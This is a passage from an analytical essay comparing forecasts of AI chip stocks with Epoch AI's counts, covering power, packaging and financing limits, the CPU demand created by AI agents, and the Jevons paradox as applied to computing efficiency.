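27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 = about 5.6 gigawatts

The 2024 forecast relies on chips doing 8 times as many operations per joule by 2030. Without better chips, the training run it projects would need over 22 gigawatts, more than its estimate of what any developer was likely to get in one place. Chips have already made most of the assumed gain. Based on rated power, Rubin does 5.4 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the H100 does 16-bit operations.

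Training runs are on schedule to reach the 2030 target, with little time to spare. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 2030 target is 400 times larger, and reaching it from mid-2025 would take a little over four years if the compute used grew fourfold each year. Sevilla and colleagues expected a single site to have between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, already has about 1.1 gigawatts. A run that needs 5.6 gigawatts would probably have to be divided among several sites.

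### From 10 million to 100 million H100-equivalents

*AI 2027* describes how AI might automate its own research and surpass humans within a few years. Dean calls his forecast of chip production informed but uncertain. It depends little on the rest of the scenario, while his later estimates of how a leading company would divide its compute depend heavily on it. He projects growth from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. Of this yearly growth, he attributes a factor of 1.35 to better chips and 1.65 to making more of them.

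Dean took his factor of 1.35 a year for the gain in performance per unit of chip area from Epoch AI's past trend and checked it against Nvidia's planned chips. He expected Rubin to do 6 × 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s, six times the H100's speed, on 2.4 times the silicon area. That is a gain of 2.5 times per unit of area over three years, or about 1.36 times a year. Rubin actually does 4 × 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s. Assuming the same area, the gain would be about 1.19 times a year in 16-bit numbers, below Dean's figure, and 1.54 times a year in 8-bit numbers, above it.

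He based the factor of 1.65 on suppliers' capacity. He expected capacity for packaging chips and for making their fast memory to each double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make and more of them fail. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of over 500 machines published the same month, supports his emphasis on quantity. It attributes the growth of training compute mainly to larger machines, the biggest of which now contain more than 100,000 chips.

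Dean's two factors multiply to 2.23, and 2.75 years at his rounded rate of 2.25 gives:

10 million × 2.25^2.75 = about 93 million

His year-by-year table reaches 100 million, partly because he expected AI systems to help design better chips during 2027. If chips stopped improving and only their number grew, the same formula would give:

10 million × 1.65^2.75 = about 40 million

This somewhat exaggerates the effect of chip progress. The formula has the whole stock grow as fast as factory output, by a factor of 1.65 a year, but a year's output was so large compared with the existing stock that the stock would have grown faster than that for some time. Dean's table also lists the total silicon area of the AI chips made each year, in multiples of an H100's area. If chips stayed as efficient as in 2024, output in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would add about 8, 14 and 23 million H100-equivalents to an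 initial 8.5 million, for a total of a little over 50 million. Better chips therefore account for about half of the 100 million.

### The forecast against the counts

Nobody publishes the number of AI chips in the world, so You and colleagues estimate it company by company. For Nvidia and AMD, they divide revenue by estimated prices. For Google's TPUs, they start from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google. For Amazon, they guess that the roughly 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two of its sites are half of the total. For Huawei, they chose a number near the top of analysts' figures for 2025 output, which ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the estimate.

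The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) covered the first count, which Epoch AI published in January 2026. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put total sales at about 16 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December. Because installation takes weeks to months, the May article estimated that only 12 to 16 million were operating at the end of the year. The table compares these figures with Dean's, taking OpenAI as the leading developer, as he did.

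| | Forecast of April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | about 6.7 million |
| Added during 2025 | 11 million | about 13 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Leading developer, late 2025 | about 1.6 million | 1.7 million (1.25 to 2.2 million) |
| Its compute spending in 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Its compute spending in 2026 | $40 billion | about $50 billion, planned |

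The estimates for the end of 2024 and for additions in 2025 follow from Epoch AI's statement that the stock tripled in 2025. Dean's total for the end of 2025 was 10% too low, well within the uncertainty of the count, but two errors partly cancelled each other out. His starting figure was too high, probably because he assumed that 2 million H100-equivalents already existed before 2023 and credited Google with many more TPUs in 2023 than Epoch AI does. He then expected the stock to roughly double in 2025, but it tripled.

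He expected AI data centres to need about 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which was too low. In January, Epoch AI put the rated power of the chips alone at over 10 gigawatts. It says a data centre draws roughly twice its chips' rating once servers, networks and cooling are included, which implies a total of roughly 20 gigawatts or more.

According to Epoch AI, total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that new capacity, meaning the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. New capacity grew faster in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market in volume. Quarterly sales of the chips Epoch AI covers rose about sixfold, from about 90,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to about 530,000 a year later.

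The quantity sold each quarter is still increasing, but its growth rate has fallen by more than half since 2023. Growth in the total stock will slow later. If new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will add about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 83 million in 2027. The stock, which tripled in 2025, would grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. Buyers may have been between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026.

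On this path the stock would reach about 53 million at the end of 2026, well above Dean's 40 million. Sales in 2027 would then need to be only 1.4 times those of 2026 for the stock to reach his 100 million. The forecast now looks slightly cautious about the number of chips, though many readers thought it aggressive in 2025. However, this comparison uses 8-bit speed, and Rubin will make up much of the 2027 total. Measured by 16-bit speed, each Rubin would add less than half as much.

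### Packaging, memory and electric power

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins them on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring, in a packaging process called CoWoS. A shortage of dies, memory or packaging can limit the number of finished chips.

Dean expected packaging and memory to limit AI chip production through 2027. He calculated that TSMC's most advanced production lines could have made about 70 million dies the size of an H100 in 2023, and that AI chips used only 3% of that capacity. Epoch AI found that he was right about 2025, when the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies.

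Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes packaging as the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025, and reports that it eased as TSMC expanded. Epoch AI estimates that memory, the largest cost, rose from 52% of spending on chip components at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic dies stayed near 13% or 14%. Halving the cost of logic would therefore cut component costs by only about 7%, which is another reason cheaper arithmetic lowers the price of AI work less than it once did.

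Logic dies are now scarce as well. *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (April 2026), from the market research firm TrendForce, reported that large technology companies were competing fiercely for TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity. Dean had thought such a shortage very unlikely before 2028. He combined the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines, but the shortage probably came early because Rubin and other new designs all need the newer 3-nanometre line. He did expect a wafer shortage after 2027 to slow the yearly growth in chip production from 1.65 times to about 1.25 times.

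Electric power is a different kind of limit because it applies to each site. A data centre cannot draw more power than its grid connection and its own generators supply, and adding to them can take years. The table shows how much compute fits in a 100-megawatt site, using Dean's figures for the power each GPU needs, including its share of the power used by the rest of the data centre. Dean's figure for Rubin was a projection, but it is consistent with the chip's actual rating.

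| GPU | Power per GPU | GPUs in 100 megawatts | H100-equivalents, 16-bit | H100-equivalents, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 kW | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| B200 | 1.7 kW | 59,000 | 147,000 | 147,000 |
| Rubin | 3.3 kW | 30,000 | 121,000 | 267,000 |

An operator who replaces H100s with Rubin GPUs gets 2.7 times the 8-bit compute from the same 100-megawatt power connection, with fewer than a third as many chips. The gain comes as soon as the new racks are running. If customers want more compute than the site can supply, the operator will keep using all 100 megawatts, so the new chips will increase the site's compute without reducing its electricity use. On these figures, a developer who needs 16-bit numbers would do better with B200s.

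Energy efficiency helps less when chips are scarce. An operator with spare power keeps old GPUs running alongside new ones, and prefers more operations per package or per stack of memory to more operations per joule.

OpenAI's compute has grown through both added power and better chips. The company disclosed that its data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into growth from about 103,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Power grew about 9.5 times and compute about 17 times, so better chips contributed a factor of about 1.8 in two years, or 1.33 a year. This factor isn't an independent measurement of efficiency, because the conversion assumes that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*).

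### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter. Compute is even more concentrated by country. Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Dean had put China's share at around 12%.

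The largest users often don't own their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI published these estimates of the compute five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
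| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the compute in operation if the total was 16 million and 51% if it was 12 million. Google DeepMind used roughly a third of the chips that Google owned. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and much of the remainder runs products such as recommendation systems. Meta's recommendation systems for Instagram are large transformers. Epoch AI lists smaller language-model companies, freely downloadable models, image and video generation, biology and robotics as likely users of the rest of the world's compute.

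OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, faster than the world's, so its share rose. Dean expected this concentration to continue, with each of the two or three largest developers having 15% to 20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about that share at the end of 2025.

### Will money run out?

According to a May 2026 Epoch AI essay, the leading developers cannot keep expanding their compute at their current pace for long, because part of that growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples, their share doubles in about 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

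Quadrupling total compute every year would be extremely expensive. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and price-performance has been rising 49% a year. Together, these rates let companies buy about 2.5 times as much new compute each year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth Epoch AI counted. For fourfold growth, spending would have to multiply by about 2.7 each year if price-performance kept improving at 49%, or by 3.1 if it returned to its long-run rate of 30%.

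You estimates AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output and about 3% of US output. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and then multiplied by 2.7 to 3.1 each year, it would reach $7 trillion to $10 trillion in 2029, or roughly 6% to 8% of today's world output. He concludes that this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

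The companies that pay for most of the expansion are also running short of cash from their operations to fund it. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. If it does, they will have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to cover the difference, and investors will want evidence that the data centres earn a return.

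The main counterargument is that customers have so far been willing to pay for more compute than suppliers can provide. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending that grows this fast can pay for more chips than the cloud companies' current profits would. But it shows only that a few developers can still raise their spending quickly, and those same developers will run out of room to increase their share.

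The stock of AI compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. Dean forecasts a stock of 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, 60 million of them added that year, and assumes that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. If spending then stayed flat and no chips wore out, the stock would grow by another 84 million in 2028.

| Year | Added (millions) | Stock at year's end (millions) | Growth of the stock |
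|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 84 | 184 | 1.84 times |
| 2029 | 118 | 302 | 1.64 times |
| 2030 | 165 | 466 | 1.55 times |

Better chips account for a little over a third of the growth in Dean's forecast up to 2027, measured on a logarithmic scale. If spending stayed flat, they would be the only reason that each year's purchases added more compute than the last, and growth in total compute would keep slowing towards 1.4 times a year, the rate at which chips improve. A developer with a constant share of the world's compute would see its own capacity grow no faster than the total, after years in which OpenAI's grew fourfold.

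## Are general-purpose servers being replaced, or do AI agents need more of them?

Supercomputing centres and the largest internet companies have moved much of their computing from CPUs to accelerators, but most business software still runs on CPUs. AI agents now add to the demand for CPUs because most of the software they use runs on CPUs. CPU makers' sales grew in 2026, although buyers spend far more on accelerators.

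### Huang's replacement argument

At Computex in 2023, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he expected every data centre to change from CPUs to accelerators, according to AI Business. He said most operators could not get more electricity, so they would put accelerators into the buildings they already had. He also said this era of computing "does not need new applications" because it could succeed with old ones. On this view, GPU sales would keep growing even if new AI products disappointed, because owners would still be replacing the machines that run existing software.

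He put a rough sum on this in late 2025. Speaking to investors, he said that non-AI software, from data processing to engineering simulation, accounted for "hundreds of billions of dollars" of cloud computing spending each year, and a post by NVIDIA adds that many such programs are moving quickly to its GPUs. (Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, but Nvidia's board reinstated him as president and chief executive on 23 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026).)

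Customers pay that sum to run this software now, but they would pay much less on accelerators if accelerators are as cheap as Huang claims. Suppose the software costs $300 billion a year to run and half of it suits accelerators. If accelerators run that half for a fifth of the price, it would cost $30 billion instead of $150 billion. If they are 44 times cheaper, as the 2023 slide implies, it would cost only $3.4 billion. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the three months to October 2026 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

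Moving existing work to accelerators therefore cannot sustain GPU sales anywhere near their present level. Customers would also have to run far more computing than they do now, on old applications or new ones. Huang's point about electricity depends on that growth. An operator who replaces CPU servers with GPUs in a full building gets much more capacity from the same power supply, but the purchase pays off only if someone uses that capacity.

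### Which work has moved?

Recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and products that people see online, are the best example for Huang's argument. They existed long before chatbots, and companies such as Meta now run them as large neural networks on accelerators. NVIDIA says the biggest internet companies are moving search and recommendations from older statistical methods to generative AI, and puts the resulting investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't say over what period. However, these companies mostly replaced small models with much larger ones that would have been impractical on CPUs, rather than moving existing programs to cheaper chips, so most of the computing is new.

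Some data processing has moved from CPUs to GPUs. Snowflake, which sells cloud software for storing and analysing data, now includes Nvidia's programming libraries in its machine-learning product. In Nvidia's own tests, an A10 GPU trained a random forest, a common method for making predictions from tables of data, 5 times as fast as CPUs did. It ran HDBSCAN, which groups similar data points, up to 200 times as fast.

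Whether a speedup saves money depends on the price of the machine and on the rest of the job. Suppose a GPU machine rents for three times the price of a CPU machine. A job that only trains a random forest then costs 40% less on the GPU machine. If training takes only half of the job's time on the CPU machine and the rest runs no faster on the GPU machine, then by Amdahl's law the whole job runs only 1.7 times as fast and costs 1.8 times as much.

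GPUs can also do well on some irregular work. Graph500 ranks computers by how fast they search a huge network of connections, which involves reading from scattered places in memory. NVIDIA reports that 8,192 H100s searched a network with 35 trillion connections more than twice as fast as the next machine on the list, which used about 150,000 CPUs. Each GPU did the work of at least 36 CPUs, though much of that gap may come from the age of the CPUs, which NVIDIA does not give.

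Ordinary business software, such as booking systems, payroll and their databases, mostly stays on CPUs. A typical request does little arithmetic, takes many branches and reads a few records from scattered places, so most of a GPU's thousands of identical units would sit idle. Lee and colleagues found a GPU slower than a CPU even at sorting, a basic database operation. Companies would also have to pay programmers to rewrite software that already works, often for a program that keeps a server busy for a few minutes a day. This software seems to have moved slowly, since Huang was still describing hundreds of billions of dollars of yearly spending as an opportunity more than two years after his Computex speech.

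### How far have supercomputers moved?

Scientific simulation has moved furthest from CPUs to accelerators. The usual evidence is the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. NVIDIA's *The Great Flip* reports that nearly 70% of the top 100 machines used only CPUs in 2019, and that 88 of the top 100 had accelerators by late 2025.

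The full list has changed more slowly. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) counted 276 machines with accelerators in June 2026, up from 255 six months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) put the number at 291, or 58%, in November. Together, the two counts for late 2025 show that only 167 of the 400 machines below the top 100, or 42%, had accelerators. Nvidia's statistic therefore describes the largest supercomputers, whose owners have the most to gain from lower electricity bills and can afford to rewrite their programs.

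NVIDIA says electricity was the original reason for the switch. It calculates that the five most efficient machines in late 2025, all with its GPUs, averaged 70.1 billion operations per second per watt, while the best CPU-only machines averaged 15.5 billion. Yet LineShine in Shenzhen, the fastest supercomputer since June 2026, has no accelerators. The table compares it with two American machines that have AMD accelerators and with Fugaku, an older Japanese machine that uses only CPUs. An exaflop/s is a billion billion operations per second, and a petaflop/s is a thousandth of that.

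| Machine | Accelerators? | 64-bit speed (exaflop/s) | Billion operations per second per watt | Mixed-precision speed (exaflop/s) | Speed on memory-heavy test (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | No | 2.20 | 52 | 7.9 | 22.0 |
| El Capitan | Yes | 1.81 | 61 | 16.7 | 17.4 |
| Frontier | Yes | 1.35 | 55 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Fugaku | No | 0.44 | 15 | 2.0 | 16.0 |

LineShine does over three times as much work per watt as Fugaku and comes close to the accelerated machines. Its peak speed corresponds to 128 operations per core per clock cycle, compared with 32 for Fugaku, and its clock runs at only 1.55 GHz. Its designers evidently gave each core much more arithmetic hardware and ran it slowly, which is also how GPU designers save energy. A chip classified as a CPU can therefore have much of what makes an accelerator efficient.

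LineShine performs less well with the short number formats that AI uses. In the mixed-precision test, which lets a machine do most of the calculation in shorter numbers, it ran 3.6 times as fast as in the 64-bit test and came fourth. El Capitan ran 9.6 times as fast as in its own 64-bit test, and a SoftBank machine with Nvidia's B200 GPUs ran 24.4 times as fast. The memory-heavy test, which resembles simulations that spend most of their time fetching scattered data, favours CPUs more. Fugaku nearly matches El Capitan on it despite having a quarter of the 64-bit speed. In its June announcement, TOP500 concluded that there is "no single dominant technology path" to the fastest machines.

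The list is also a poor guide to computing in general, because owners choose whether to enter their machines and most AI data centres are absent. Its 500 machines together reached 19.57 exaflop/s in November 2026. About 500,000 H100s could match that if each ran as fast as the 14,400 in Microsoft's Eagle, which reached 0.56 exaflop/s. Epoch AI counts 15.8 million H100-equivalents in the largest known AI data centres, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

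The TOP500 also omits ordinary company servers, so it provides almost no information about the business software in Huang's argument. The list has also become a weaker guide to new supercomputers. The November edition had 27 new machines, the fewest ever, which ITPro attributes to AI companies buying up memory and other components.

### CPU sales have risen anyway

Company accounts give a rough idea of how chip spending divides. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $75 billion in the quarter from February to April 2026, according to Observer. At about the same time, Intel reported quarterly revenue of $13.6 billion and AMD reported $10.3 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about three times their combined total, and the gap with server CPU sales alone is wider, because Intel and AMD also sell chips for personal computers and AMD sells accelerators.

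These figures do not show how spending on whole servers is split between accelerated and general-purpose machines. Nvidia's total includes networking equipment and its own CPUs but excludes the accelerators that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Intel's and AMD's processor sales exclude the memory, storage and assembly that buyers of CPU servers also pay for. Most of the money clearly goes to accelerators, but the exact share is uncertain.

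CPU sales appear to be growing, whereas they would probably fall if accelerators were simply replacing CPU servers. Intel's revenue rose 7% over the year and AMD's rose 38%. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that she expected CPU revenue to grow 70% in the following quarter, and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that customers were asking for CPUs to support AI. Both companies sell CPUs, so they have an interest in describing demand as strong.

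Huang now makes a similar argument. On an earnings call in May 2026, he said that the world has a billion human computer users but will have billions of agents, which will need many more CPUs. Nvidia had introduced a new CPU, Vera, in March, and he estimated the market for CPUs at $200 billion. Observer's report of the estimate doesn't give a date for that market or list what it includes. The estimate is about twice the combined annual revenue of Intel and AMD from all their products, at the rate they reported that spring, so Huang must be assuming that the market will grow a lot or defining it very broadly.

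Observer also reports that Nvidia said it had already made $20 billion from CPUs in 2026. This was more likely Nvidia's forecast for the whole year. Exame's *Mais de 80% dos supercomputadores mais rápidos do mundo* (2026), which relays Nvidia's numbers, put total shipments of Grace, the CPU before Vera, at nearly 2.5 million by June 2026. Nvidia would have had to charge about $8,000 for every Grace chip it had ever shipped to reach $20 billion.

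If $20 billion is the yearly figure, CPUs bring in about 5% of the $424 billion in revenue Nvidia can expect for its fiscal year ending in January 2027. In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said demand for Vera was very strong and that she expected CPU revenue to more than double in the next fiscal year. The company forecasts 75% growth in total revenue, so its CPU business should grow faster than the rest but remain much smaller than its GPU business.

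Agents cannot explain all of the increase. Every accelerator server contains CPUs, so rising GPU sales also increase CPU sales. Nvidia's Rubin racks, for example, have 36 CPUs for 72 GPUs. Simon Leopold, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Observer that the number of CPUs per accelerator was rising, though he was unsure whether it would reach one to one. Some customers may also be replacing old servers. The sales figures do not separate these causes, so the claim that agents contribute to the increase depends on measurements of what agents do.

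### How much CPU work does an agent create?

An agent alternates between a model and tools. The model runs on an accelerator and writes an instruction, such as a command to search files or test a program. A CPU carries out the instruction and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing the next step. Until the result arrives, the accelerator has no more work to do on that task. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) points out that the usual language-model benchmarks do not capture this pattern well.

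Raj, Wang and Krishna (2025) measured it for five agents in *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*. Two of the three researchers work at Georgia Tech and one at Intel, where Raj was an intern at the time. They timed each agent on a server with a 48-core Intel CPU and one Nvidia B200 GPU. The energy columns below come from the paper's April 2026 revision, which added measurements on a machine with a Grace CPU and an H200 GPU. These columns count only the energy used above what the idle machine draws. The batch size is the number of tasks the agent handles at once.

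| Agent and its task | Work outside the model | Time for that work | CPU share of energy, batches of 1–8 | CPU share of energy, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haystack, answering questions from documents | Searching 305 GB of text | 6.0–8.0 s (84.5–90.6% of the total) | 61% | 61% |
| LangChain, answering questions from the web | Finding and shortening web pages | Up to 4.2 s and 3.5 s | 43–52% | 42% |
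| ChemCrow, chemistry research | Finding and downloading papers | 4.0–10.1 s | 35–40% | 42% |
| SWE-Agent, writing software | Running commands and Python programs | 43.8–78.7% of the total | 10–16% | 33% |
| Toolformer, solving maths problems | Calling an online calculator | 1.4–1.7 s | 11–18% | 11–12% |

The headline result, that tools can take up to 90.6% of an agent's time, comes from Haystack and depends on the search method. Raj and colleagues had the CPU compare each question with every document, while many services use approximate methods that examine far fewer. They justify this exact search by citing earlier tests in which it led to clearly better answers. They also cite Quinn, Nouri and colleagues, who found that exact search of 200 GB took over 75% of the time even with a much larger model, Llama 3 70B.

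Time is also a poor measure of how many CPUs an agent needs, because the agent spends some of it waiting for other companies' computers. Toolformer's calculator runs on the servers of WolframAlpha, an online maths service, and ChemCrow spends much of its tool time downloading papers. A CPU can wait for hundreds of replies at once, and Raj and colleagues found that fetching web pages for 128 tasks together took hardly longer than fetching them for one. Haystack, LangChain and SWE-Agent are better evidence for higher CPU demand, because searching documents, shortening pages and running programs keep the CPU busy.

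The energy figures avoid this problem, but they depend on the hardware and the batch size. In the first version of the study, which used an AMD workstation CPU and an H200, one LangChain task used 22 joules in the CPU and 86 joules in the GPU. With 128 tasks at once, these fell to an average of 14 and 18 joules per task. Batching cut GPU energy per task by 79% but CPU energy by only 36%, so the CPU's share of their combined energy rose from 20% to 44%. On the newer machine, the CPU's share was already 43–52% for small batches.

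The size of the model probably matters most. The LangChain model was small enough to run on one GPU. If a larger model used ten times as much GPU energy and the tools did the same work, the CPU's share of energy at the largest batch size would fall from 44% to about 7%. Companies that use frontier models for agents would then see a much smaller effect than the study's headline figures, unless those agents run heavier tools, such as long test suites for large programs.

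Faster GPUs do little to speed up agents that spend most of their time running tools on CPUs. On one set of coding problems, SWE-Agent spent 78.7% of its time running commands and programs. Even if the GPU's work took no time, the agent would run only 1.27 times as fast, because the CPU's work would take as long as before. Speeding it up further would require faster CPUs or redesigned tools.

Better scheduling can partly substitute for adding CPUs. When 128 LangChain tasks ran at once, there were more running programs than CPU cores, and shortening the web pages took 6.3 seconds, up from 2.9 seconds with 64 tasks. When Raj and colleagues ran the 128 tasks in two groups of 64, the median task finished in 5.3 seconds instead of 11.2, and the slowest tasks took about as long as before.

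### What do forecasts that count only accelerators miss?

Epoch AI's chip counts and Dean's forecast, described earlier, measure the world's AI capacity in H100-equivalents, which leave out CPUs. This works well for the main stage of training, in which accelerators do nearly all the arithmetic, but less well for agents and for later stages of training in which a model learns by attempting tasks, because a CPU has to run the programs the model writes.

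The number of agent tasks a data centre can finish is

tasks per second = the smaller of (GPU capacity ÷ GPU work per task) and (CPU capacity ÷ CPU work per task)

The LangChain measurements show how close the CPU and GPU limits can be. With 64 tasks at once, the CPU took 2.9 seconds to shorten the web pages, or about 22 tasks per second. The GPU took 2.6 seconds to write the answers, or about 25 tasks per second. If an operator overlaps the two stages, the CPU limits throughput. Replacing the B200 with a GPU twice as fast would double the server's H100-equivalents, but the server would not finish tasks any faster. To keep the GPU busy, the operator would need more than one 48-core CPU per GPU, compared with one CPU for every two GPUs in Nvidia's racks. This ratio is at the high end, because Vera has more cores than the Intel chip in the test and larger models need fewer CPUs per GPU.

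CPUs also compete with accelerators for electricity. By Dean's figures, a 100-megawatt site can hold about 30,000 Rubin GPUs at 3.3 kilowatts each. If agents needed an extra 500 watts of CPU and memory for each GPU, the same site would hold about 26,000, or 13% fewer. A forecast that ignored this extra power would overstate the site's AI compute by about 15%. CPUs and accelerators may also compete for manufacturing capacity, since TSMC makes CPUs for both AMD and Nvidia and its most advanced lines are already short of capacity.

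Forecasts based on spending have the same problem, but the error is small compared with the growth of the industry. If CPUs for agents raised the CPU share of an AI company's hardware budget from 5% to 15%, the money left for accelerators would fall by about 11%. At the recent growth rate of new AI capacity, 2.5-fold a year, the company's accelerator purchases would reach the forecast level about six weeks late.

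## When does greater efficiency raise total consumption?

Huang's case for GPU sales depends on customers buying far more computing as it gets cheaper. Economists have argued about this kind of response since the 19th century, mostly in relation to fuel. When a unit of fuel does more work, people want more of that work done, and the extra use offsets part of the saving. If the extra use exceeds the saving, total fuel use rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. In AI, whether total consumption rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price and on whether consumption is measured in operations, dollars or joules.

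### Jevons on coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase its consumption. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect better engines and furnaces to make Britain's coal last longer. An industry's coal use equals the number of its plants multiplied by the average amount each one burns. He reasoned that if blast furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts capital, iron gets cheaper, and customers buy more of it. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Where this did not happen within one industry, he expected its growth to raise coal use in others.

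Jevons's most striking example was Scottish iron. Ironmakers cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third, but their total coal consumption rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. He also described Thomas Savery's early steam engine, which "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". It was so expensive to run that hardly anyone used it. Engines became about ten times as efficient in under a century, and mines, factories and waterworks adopted them.

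Jevons did not apply the argument to household coal, which was about a third of the total, because he thought that most of what households saved would stay in the ground. He also thought that extending old uses, such as by building longer railways and bigger ships, would meet growing obstacles, but he saw no limit to finding new uses.

Jevons's evidence shows that efficiency and consumption rose together, but not that efficiency caused the whole rise. Railway builders were buying huge amounts of iron in the same decades, and a writer he quotes attributes the growth of the iron trade only "in some part" to cheaper smelting. According to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014), John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated" in 1936, though ecological economists now regard the chapter on efficiency as pioneering.

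### Khazzoom, Brookes and the size of the rebound

Economists returned to the question after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when governments promoted efficiency as a way to save energy. Daniel Khazzoom, an American economist, argued in 1980 that standards for household appliances would save less than engineers calculated, because people use an appliance more when it costs less to run. Leonard Brookes, a British energy economist, argued that across a whole economy, using energy more productively speeds up growth and so raises energy use. In 1992 Harry Saunders named their combined claim the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate.

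Economists call the lost part of a saving the rebound:

rebound = (expected saving − actual saving) / expected saving

Suppose a factory uses 100 units of energy and an improvement halves the energy needed for each product. The expected saving is 50 units. If the factory then makes more products and uses 70 units in total, it saves only 30. The rebound is the share of the expected saving that is lost, in this case 40%. If the factory uses 110 units, the rebound is 120%. Economists call a rebound below 100% partial and one above 100% backfire, or the Jevons paradox.

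A survey of this literature also has to decide which effects to count. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on the electricity used for computing, cites work that separates direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound. Direct rebound is extra use of the service that became cheaper. Indirect rebound occurs when people spend the money they saved on other things that need energy. Economy-wide rebound occurs when cheaper services raise output generally.

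Britain's national energy research centre, UKERC (2007), reviewed the evidence for the strongest version of the postulate, that every cost-effective efficiency improvement raises energy use above what it would otherwise have been. It concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to support this claim. Efficiency gains in particular technologies can still backfire, but this has to be shown case by case.

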